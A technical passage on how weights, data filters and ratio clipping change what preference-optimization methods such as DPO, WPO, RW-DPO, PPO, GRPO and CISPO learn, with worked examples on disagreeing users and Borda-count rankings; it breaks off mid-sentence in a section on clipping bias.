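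Its slope is zero when $q\,g^{+}(1-\sigma(u)) = (1-q)\,g^{-}\sigma(u)$. Solving for the margin gives a formula that appears in Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*:

$$u^{*}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^{+}}{g^{-}}.$$

The first term is the log-odds of the labels. The second is zero whenever the two weights are equal, so if a team multiplied this pair's loss by 100 or by 0.01, a model that could fit any value of $u$ would still learn to predict $q$.

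Giving comparisons unequal weight can change which response DPO favors. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response and the minority's labels count double, the fitted share for the first response is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. Any weight above 1.5 on the minority's labels would also reverse the majority preference. DPO divides the log-odds of the fitted share by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ makes the effect on the policy much larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, training without the weights multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 58 compared with the reference policy, while training with them divides those odds by about 18.

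A weight that changes when the label is swapped can shift the fitted share. Weights based on the record's loss or on the length of the winning response would change. Weights based on the prompt or on the combined length of the two responses would stay the same, so they cancel. A weight based on the size of the model's margin would also stay the same, but it cancels only if the training code treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

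The cancellation fails for a pair with zero weight, which drops out of the loss, so its margin depends on what the model learned from other data. The argument also assumes that each pair's margin can be set separately, which DPO doesn't allow. Each response has one score, so among three responses the margins on two pairs determine the third. Disagreement between types of users can produce shares that no set of scores fits. A policy with too few parameters may also be unable to fit the shares, even when everyone agrees.

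### A policy that can't fit every comparison

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Every policy that the model can represent corresponds to a reward function, and together these form a set $\mathcal{R}$. Given unlimited labels from a true reward function, DPO picks the member of $\mathcal{R}$ that minimizes

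$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\;\|\;p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$, $p_r$ is the probability that the candidate reward function $r$ implies, and $n$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. If the true reward function belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, every term can be zero at once, whatever the counts. Otherwise the counts determine which pairs fit badly, as they do when users disagree. A weight on a pair multiplies its count, so it has the same effect as collecting that pair more or less often.

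The example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely. Comparisons between the first and third responses push $\theta$ up, because the first is better. The other two kinds of comparison favor the second response and push $\theta$ down.

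| Comparisons (1st–2nd, 2nd–3rd, 1st–3rd) | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |

The best response becomes the most likely one when the counts are balanced. When they are unbalanced, it becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below its level before training. More data in the same proportions would give the same result. Every label comes from the same reward function, so users don't disagree here as they do in the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues.

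When every pair starts with the same number of comparisons, DPO prefers the wrong response once comparisons between the first and third responses count more than about 3.65 times as much as those for each other pair. With equal counts, DPO puts the right response on top but wrongly ranks the third response above the first, because this policy always places the third response between the other two.

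A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that it is still limited in the same way, because there are vastly more possible prompts and responses than parameters. They contrast DPO with two-stage RLHF, in which training the policy cannot lower the average reward if the reward model is accurate. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's reward, restricted so that it accounts only for what the policy cannot express. In the example, AuxDPO gives the best response a 51% probability with either set of counts.

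They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from AI ratings. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. In smaller models, AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer, or a small set of added parameters, was trainable. This fits the theory, since a model with fewer trainable parameters can fit fewer reward functions. But these experiments didn't vary the counts, and the test has checkable answers, so the results don't show how much unequal weights would change a large model's handling of human preferences.

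### Weighted Preference Optimization

If the counts matter, someone has to decide which counts are right. One candidate is the mix of pairs that the current policy would itself produce, since those are the responses whose ranking will affect users. DPO instead trains on a fixed dataset, often sampled from an older model. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) to imitate training on the policy's own responses without generating new ones. It multiplies each record's DPO loss by

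$$w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

the product of the current policy's probabilities for the two responses. The weight is the same whichever response won. By the cancellation result, it would therefore make no difference to a policy that could fit every comparison.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this is not the correct importance weight. If the reference policy produced the data, the correct one is

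$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\;\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. It then produces the pair of the first and second responses six times as often as the pair of the second and third. Before the first training step, the current policy is identical to the reference policy, so the data need no correction and every pair should have a weight of 1. WPO gives the first pair a weight of 0.18 and the second a weight of 0.03, which turns the 6 to 1 ratio into 36 to 1. The implied target is a mix dominated by pairs that are common under both the reference policy and the current one.

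Leaving out the denominator would be harmless only if the model that produced the data had given every response the same probability. Ackermann and colleagues consider WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic when nobody knows which model that was. Zhou and colleagues also proposed three rescaled versions of the weight, which leave out the denominator too.

The evidence that WPO helps anyway is mixed. In Ackermann and colleagues' table, WPO beats DPO in three settings and trails it in three, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, WPO won 47.0% of comparisons against reference summaries, and DPO won 43.7%. On a chatbot task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, WPO won 64.5% and DPO won 67.6%. A large reward model judged the comparisons in place of humans, and only the first of these settings used more than one random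 seed.

The correct weight is hard to use because it can be enormous. Ackermann and colleagues apply it to the reward model in RLHF, which they retrain as the policy changes. The weight matters there if the reward model, like a DPO policy, can't fit every comparison. To control the variance, they raise the weights to the power 0.001 in all their language-model experiments. That step alone turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so the procedure almost ignores the weights, as a very low cap does in the drug example.

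The method still raised the small Pythia model's win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. But most of the gain may come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a single-seed comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the new penalty, and 68.6% for the two-stage version of the full method. Adding a third stage raised the full method's win rate to 71.7%.

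### Treating disagreement as noise

Other methods deliberately make weights depend on the label, to correct for errors in the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response, and 20% of labels are then flipped by accident. The share of labels favoring the first response falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Giving the labels that favor the first response 1.18 times the weight of the others restores their share to 60%. But the share would also be 56% if 56% of people preferred the first response and nobody made mistakes. In that case, the same weight would overstate the majority.

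Qu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a method can learn the right weights by checking the model against clean comparisons. Because clean comparisons are scarce, in practice they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and look for weights that keep the model's preference the same for both versions. This tests whether the model is consistent, and a model that always matches one group of annotators' preferences could pass as easily as one that represents both groups.

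Their theory at least allows a clean preference to be split 60 to 40. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists annotator disagreement as a source of noise, alongside ambiguity and labeling errors. In one of its two noise models, the correct label always favors the response with the higher reward, so if a pair's labels split 60 to 40, 40% of them count as wrong, and without noise they would be unanimous. *PORT* also weights individual tokens inside the sigmoid, where even a weight that is independent of the label doesn't cancel out. For instance, halving all the token weights would make the policy move twice as far from the reference to fit the same labels.

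Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, take a position between these two. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each record a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the label conveys the true preference instead of its opposite. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of $p$, the method uses

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

in its place. At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $w = 0.5$ the record carries no information, and at $w = 0$ it counts as a vote for the other response.

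Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit. The method then lowers the reliability it assigns to labels the model strongly contradicts, trains again, and repeats. Close calls keep full weight because the contradiction has to exceed a cutoff. However, the method can discount labels from people who disagree with the majority where the model is confident. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first response, and the method assigns a reliability of 0.9 to the dissenters' labels and 1 to everyone else's. A model free to fit this pair would predict a 90% preference for the first response. If the dissenters' reliability were below about 0.83, it would predict 100%.

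This correction is reasonable if the dissenters mislabeled the pair by accident. Luo and colleagues describe a reversed comparison as one where "the annotator prefers the inferior response", which presumes that one response is inferior for everybody. They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Even if we knew the true rewards, and flipped and unflipped labels were equally common, we would have a 20% chance of misjudging whether a single label on a pair with an 80–20 preference had been flipped. Recovering every flip requires nearly unanimous preferences.

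The RW-DPO experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels randomly flipped. A reward model judged the results against those of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equally good. With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate was 34.5% for ordinary DPO and 55.1% for RW-DPO. Even with no labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate was 52.8%, although its accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly.

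The method improved the scores even though it didn't identify the flipped labels very well. It flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the unflipped ones. When 10% of labels were flipped, about three-quarters of its total correction fell on unflipped labels. Random flips are also a favorable test because they are unrelated to the content of the responses, whereas sincere dissent usually has a pattern, such as a group that prefers shorter answers. In simulations where flips depended on a feature of the comparison, RW-DPO still had the lowest error of the practical methods, but its error rose from 0.38 to 0.53. These experiments used known flips and involved no people who disagreed, so they can't show what happens to a minority's preferences.

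### Why weights can fade in large networks

Unequal weights might matter less than they seem to, because large networks can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in favor of either class. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

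The cancellation formula suggests why. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share on each pair is 0% or 100% and the log-odds are infinite. Adding a finite $\log(g^+/g^-)$ doesn't change them. A model that can fit every label therefore keeps increasing its margins, even when the weight depends on the label.

How quickly a weight's effect fades depends on the shape of the loss. When a margin $u$ is large, the logistic loss is approximately $e^{-u}$. Multiplying it by $w$ gives $e^{-(u-\log w)}$, so a weight of 256 is equivalent to lowering the margin by 5.5. That change matters when margins are around 3 but hardly matters when they are in the hundreds. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear models that can separate the data, weights change how fast training approaches its final solution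 but not the solution itself. The remaining gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

Xu and colleagues show that the weights do affect the final solution when a linear model can't separate the data. Stopping training early or strongly penalizing large parameters also preserves their influence. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the exponential tail of the loss. With a loss that falls like $1/u$, where $u$ is the margin, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which still matters however large the margin gets. DPO's standard logistic loss has an exponential tail,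 so this remedy doesn't apply to it.

DPO's KL penalty doesn't stop margins from growing, so it isn't the kind of regularization that keeps weights effective. If the only label on a pair favors the first response, the DPO loss keeps falling as that response becomes more probable relative to the second, whatever the value of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ slows the margin's growth. At 0.01, the value Luo and colleagues use, a margin of 5.5 requires the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities to be 550 larger than it was under the reference policy.

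The main reason to expect weights to matter in DPO is that training is short. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to recognize paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but the models with more extreme weights needed over 100 to settle. Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO for one pass and Luo and colleagues for two. Ackermann and colleagues found that both DPO and WPO got worse with longer training, and for summarization they reported results after 100,000 samples from a dataset of 278,496 pairs. These runs stop well before the point where the effect of weights faded in the earlier experiments.

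That comparison is indirect, since the experiments on fading used classifiers, not DPO. The RW-DPO results show that treating individual records differently can alter a model within two passes, but RW-DPO's loss isn't an ordinary loss multiplied by a weight. When $w$ is below 1, the loss levels off as the model contradicts the label more strongly, instead of growing without limit. WPO is a more direct test of multiplied weights, and its differences from DPO were small and went in both directions.

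The theory that the effect of weights fades during training does not cover dropped records. It requires every weight to be above zero, because a model can't fit an example it never sees. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the networks assigned more test images to the other class. Giving the remaining examples of the smaller class extra weight did not restore the balance.

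## Disagreeing users: how dropping comparisons can reverse a ranking

When users disagree, even a model that could represent any policy may be unable to fit every comparison. The number of comparisons for each pair then influences which response DPO ranks first, so a team can change the top response by dropping comparisons, even if it chooses which ones to drop without looking at annotators or labels.

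Shirali and colleagues model disagreement with user types. Everyone of the same type has the same reward function, but the types' reward functions differ. Each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so the share of the whole population that prefers $y$ to $y'$, its win rate, is an average over types $t$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\sigma\big(r_t(y) - r_t(y')\big)\big].$$

### Average reward and Borda count

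The average reward of a response is $\mathbb{E}_t[r_t(y)]$, where common types count for more than rare ones. Shirali and colleagues defend this target partly on the grounds that comparisons can't identify a constant added to all of one type's rewards, since choices depend only on reward differences. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that never depends on such constants. This excludes, for example, maximizing the reward of the worst-off type. They accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they call the choice a social and policy question. Their target also requires rewards to be comparable between people. In this model, a large reward gap means that a user chooses very consistently, which may not mean that the user cares a lot.

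DPO has a different target when users disagree. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the dataset's responses to a prompt come. The Borda count of a response, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, is the probability that a random user prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

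A draw of $y$ itself counts as half a win. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO's rewards rank responses by their Borda counts. The same holds for a reward model that gives every response its own score.

The proof takes only a few lines. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in one response's score $r(y)$ makes no difference, so the slope is zero. Working out the slope gives

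$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = B(y).$$

The fitted model must match each response's average win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated the result for RLHF.

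If all users have the same rewards, the Borda order matches the reward order whatever $\mathcal{D}$ is. The two orders can differ when users disagree, because each user's probability of preferring a response stays between 0% and 100% however large the reward gap. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one response to another, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The other 10% find the first response offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for the second. The average reward is −0.1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second, but the first wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO prefers it. If the offended users gave the first response −100 instead, its win rate would barely change.

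That is not always a defect. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses, which some people would want from a compromise. The classic complaint about Borda is that it favors bland ones. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the other lengths, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each, so they have the highest Borda count when all three lengths are equally common in the data.

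### Two types of user and three responses

Unlike average reward, Borda count also depends on $\mathcal{D}$. The earlier example has two equally common types of user. Type A gives the three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. Applying $\sigma$ to the reward gaps gives the win rates.

| Comparison | Type A | Type B | All users |
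|---|---|---|---|
| First preferred to second | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| First preferred to third | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| Second preferred to third | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

The second response narrowly beats the first when users compare them directly, but the first does better against the third. Suppose the third response makes up a share $s$ of the sampled responses and each of the others makes up $d = (1-s)/2$. Then

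$$B(y_1) - B(y_2) = -0.0042\,d + 0.0545\,s.$$

The first term comes from direct comparisons between the two responses, and the second term comes from their comparisons with the third response. At $s = 0.02$, the first response's Borda count is 50.05% and the second's is 50.14%, so DPO prefers the second. At $s = 0.04$, the counts are 50.20% and 50.18%, so DPO prefers the first. The order changes at about $s = 0.037$. These are exact win rates, so more data would not change the result.

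No single set of scores can fit these three win rates. Their log-odds are −0.01 for the first response over the second, 0.08 for the second over the third, and 0.30 for the first over the third. If scores could fit all three, the last number would be the sum of the other two, which is 0.07. DPO fits the pairs with more comparisons more closely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first two responses, DPO ranks the second slightly above the first. With enough comparisons against the third, DPO ranks the first response highest, because its lead over the third is larger than the second's.

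Near the tipping point, the policy changes very little. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the odds of the second response over the first by about 4% relative to the reference policy when $s = 0.02$, and lowers them by less than 1% when $s = 0.04$. The error grows as the third response becomes more common. When all three are equally common, DPO roughly doubles the odds of the first response over the second, whereas training on the average reward would multiply the odds of the second over the first by about 150.

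### What this implies for filters

Shirali and colleagues varied the sampling distribution but didn't test filters. The effect of filters is an inference from their theorem, though a fairly direct one, because dropping comparisons changes how often each response appears.

Suppose the third response has a 4% share and DPO prefers the first. A team then discards half of all comparisons that involve the third response, perhaps because it is long and uses a lot of memory. The remaining data are equivalent to a share of 2.04%, so DPO now prefers the second response. Suppose instead that the share starts at 2%, where DPO prefers the second response, and the team discards half of the comparisons between the first and second responses because their labels look random. The remaining data are then equivalent to a share of 3.9%, and DPO prefers the first response.

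Neither filter depends on the label or on who provided it. On every pair, both types of user lose the same fraction of their comparisons, and the split stays the same. Yet the winner changes between type A's favorite and type B's favorite. Checking that every group of annotators loses the same share of its data would therefore miss this problem.

Duplicates have a similar effect. If the third response has a 2% share and the sampler starts producing an equally common paraphrase of it, the two versions together have a 3.9% share, which is enough to make the first response win. Removing the paraphrase would undo this. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of near-copies in a dataset often reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. They describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' uniqueness. A response's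 uniqueness is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split one response's weight. This reweighting protects the ranking from accidents of sampling, but someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

If a response's win rate against every alternative is at least as high as another response's, no choice of $\mathcal{D}$ can rank it below that response. A team with enough labels could check for this before filtering. The guarantee applies when the responses in the remaining pairs still look like independent draws from a single distribution. A length limit on each response preserves this property, but keeping only pairs with similar quality scores generally doesn't. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), notes that there is no obvious way to extend the link with Borda count to such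 data. The rewards still depend on how many comparisons each pair has, but they no longer follow a simple voting rule.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the set of outputs that annotators see as part of "ballot design". In these terms, a filter that drops comparisons changes the ballot after annotators have voted.

### Evidence from opinion surveys

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether such reversals occur with real disagreement. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from very likely (A) to not at all likely (D). The researchers divided them into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who named neither party or refused to answer (7%). They estimated each group's reward for every option from how often its members chose it, then calculated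 the results if people compared the options in pairs.

When all four options were equally common, option C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. Option D had the highest average reward. Changing how often each option appeared, by moving a fifth of the probability from some options to others (a total variation distance of 0.2), changed which option had the highest Borda count.

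This question was chosen as an illustration, so the broader results are more informative. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, moving the distribution by a distance of less than 0.23, which is not an extreme change, was enough to alter the ranking.

The survey respondents chose one option about themselves and never compared chatbot responses. The pairwise win rates come from a model, and the researchers grouped people only by party, so other groupings could give different numbers. The results suggest that ordinary political disagreement can produce reversals, but they don't show how often a filter causes one in a real preference dataset.

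### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward

A better loss function can't fix the problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn to rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons, or even guarantee doing slightly better than chance. This holds even with only two responses and two types of user.

Different populations can produce the same labels. Suppose 60% of labels favor response X over response Y. If all users are alike, each chooses X 60% of the time, and X has the higher reward by 0.4. But if 80% of users choose X about three times in four and the other 20% choose it once in a thousand, X still gets 60% of the labels, while Y has the higher average reward by 0.5. When each label comes from a different unnamed person, the two datasets are indistinguishable.

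The general proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by, say, 100, and adds indifferent users until the original people make up only 1% of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but at least 99% of the labels are now coin flips. With more scaling and dilution, the data from any two populations can be made arbitrarily similar.

In the example with 60% of labels favoring X, linking repeated labels from the same user would reveal the minority that almost never chooses X. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much reward gaps vary between users, and they add an approximate correction for this variation to DPO. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy closer to the best one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how rewards are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough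 to identify the whole distribution of user types. Deleting annotator identifiers can therefore destroy information about the target even if every comparison stays in the dataset.

If one person of each type labels every pair, keeping only the pairs on which all types agree gives an exact solution, although it discards nearly all the comparisons. In the three-response example, types A and B both prefer the first response to the second 0.25% of the time, and both prefer the second 0.67% of the time. The second response is therefore preferred in 73% of these unanimous cases, which gives log-odds of 1, equal to the number of types (2) times the difference in average reward (0.5). This works because the probability that all types prefer the same response is the product of their individual probabilities, so their reward gaps add in the exponent.

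More than 99% of the comparisons between these two responses then go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of user, any loss of this kind that is guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. To use the rest of the data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

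Discarding disagreements can therefore recover the average reward, but only if each type of user has one vote on every pair. If we instead keep the pairs on which two randomly chosen annotators agree, we square the majority's odds, so a 60% preference becomes 69% no matter how strongly the minority objects.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity rule on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using real prompts and responses but simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The rule raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% under ordinary training to 71.7% for the policy, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But they resampled the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so the experiment didn't include the data loss that would occur with real annotators.

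### How much average usefulness is at stake

A reversed ranking may lower users' average utility very little. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with distortion, which is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the possible average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number $\eta$ describes how consistently people choose. If users pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

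When each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\eta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a policy no rival policy beats on average, achieves the best possible guarantee, about 2.3 in this case. It relies on each pair's win rate, not on how many comparisons the pair has. In the three-response example, it would choose the second response at any sampling share, because that response beats both of the others. With unlimited data, downweighting a pair would therefore be harmless, although dropping it entirely would not.

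Gölz and colleagues found much worse guarantees for RLHF and DPO. When the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. In their example, one response dominates the comparison data, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The trained policy effectively has to choose between two other responses, whose rewards come almost entirely from comparisons with the dominant one. A tiny minority with strong preferences can then cause the worse of the two to be ranked higher.

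*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argues that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned rewards can be. Let $B_{\max}$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B_{\max}$. If the two distributions match, it is at most a constant times $\eta$, and no method can guarantee better, apart from the constant. The paper concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

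This gives a rough way to judge filters. Suppose annotators compare responses sampled from the reference policy, and a filter then keeps at least a tenth of every kind of response. The logarithm of the ratio then stays within 2.3 of zero ($\log 10 \approx 2.3$). If the filter keeps at least a thousandth instead, the limit rises to 6.9. If it completely removes a kind of response that the reference policy still produces, there is no finite limit and the guarantee no longer holds, so downweighting is safer than dropping by this measure.

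The guarantee concerns how often individual responses appear, so it doesn't cover filters that select particular pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then be unlimited. They construct a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before, because two of three equally large groups gain a little. The third group loses more than they gain combined, so average utility falls along the chain. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbors, however, the learned rewards rise along the chain, and the policy chooses the response with the lowest average utility. A filter that keeps only closely matched pairs could make a dataset more like this one, though nobody has shown that real filters produce anything so extreme.

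Even a good guarantee on average reward allows large changes in who benefits. In the three-response example, choosing the first response instead of the second lowers the average reward only from 5 to 4.5, but it raises type A's reward from 1 to 6 and lowers type B's from 9 to 3.

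## PPO and GRPO: clipping the probability ratio

Filters on preference data remove comparisons once, before training. Clipping in PPO and GRPO does something similar many times during training, dropping individual tokens from the update as the policy moves away from the version that produced the batch of responses. Which tokens it drops depends on the reward, and rules that depend on the reward can distort a result even with one prompt and one population. But clipping starts over with each new batch, so it might change only the course of training and not the final policy.

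### The clipped objective

Let $\rho$ be a token's probability ratio (current policy over older policy). PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. GRPO uses the same formula and gives every token the advantage $\hat{A}$ of the whole response. When the minimum is the clipped value, a small change in the policy doesn't alter it, so the token contributes no gradient.

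Suppose the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is +1, the unclipped and clipped values are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which doesn't depend on the ratio, so training stops pushing the token up. If the advantage is −1, the values are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so training keeps pushing the token down. When the ratio is below the range, training stops pushing the token down if the advantage is negative, but still pushes it up if the advantage is positive.

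| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | No gradient | Full gradient |
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Full gradient | No gradient |

The clip therefore blocks only pushes that would take a token further from the older policy, never those that would bring it back.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, writes the rule as a mask. Each token's gradient is

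$$\rho\,\hat{A}\,M\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta,$$

where $M$ is 0 in the two "no gradient" cases and 1 otherwise. This is trimming with a rule that looks at the outcome, which the propensity-score cutoff of Crump and colleagues deliberately did not. Two tokens with a ratio of 1.5 get different treatment if one appeared in a response that scored above the baseline and the other in a response that scored below it.

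MiniMax's own algorithm, CISPO, keeps each token's gradient but caps its weight. It replaces $\rho M$ with $\min(\rho, c)$ for some cap $c$, and treats that weight as a constant when computing gradients. With a cap of 1.2, a token with a ratio of 1.5 counts 1.2 times whether its response scored well or badly. PPO would drop the token in the good response and count it 1.5 times in the bad one. MiniMax acknowledges that the cap makes the gradient slightly biased.

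On the first update after sampling, the current policy and the older one are the same, so every ratio is 1 and neither rule has any effect (unless the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities). Clipping matters when training takes several steps on one batch, such as the 16 that MiniMax took.

### Rare tokens reach the upper limit first

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up at 0.012. The upper limit never affects a token that starts above about 0.83, because the limit is then greater than 1. For a token that starts at 0.9, for example, it is 1.08.

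Rare tokens also reach the upper limit after a smaller change in the model. Language models compute a score for each token, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 0.18 moves its probability from 0.01 to 0.012. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 requires an increase of 0.41, and going from 0.8 to 0.96 requires 1.79. By contrast, every token can reach the lower limit, which is 0.008 for the token at 0.01 and 0.72 for the one at 0.9.

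So the responses that lose influence at the upper limit are those that scored well after an unusual choice. MiniMax saw this with words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a change in the direction of reasoning. Its base model rarely produced these words. Their ratios rose sharply on the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch. After controlled comparisons, MiniMax attributed GRPO's failure to teach its model long chains of reasoning to clipping. It also tried the remedy in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, and found it less effective with so many updates per batch.

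When MiniMax trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in half as many training steps. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure that relates more directly to rare solutions: pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 sampled answers is correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.1% on mathematics after training with GRPO, 69.3% with DAPO and 73.2% with CISPO.

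One would expect that order if masking suppresses rare but correct solutions. But these are whole training recipes, and DAPO also differs from GRPO in how it selects and weights prompts. Rare solutions can also lose probability without any clipping. Suppose half of a model's responses to a problem are correct, and 5% of its responses use a rare correct method. By a formula from Plyusov and colleagues, 66% of groups of eight responses contain both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare method, compared with 45% of groups of two and 19% of groups of 32. An update on such a group can make the other correct answers more likely and the rare method less likely.

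### How far clipping can bias a gradient

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, bound the bias that results from limiting each ratio to between $1-c$ and $1+c$ while keeping the gradient, as CISPO does at the upper end. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the tokens and $\pi$ the one in training. The average gradient then differs from the correct one by at most

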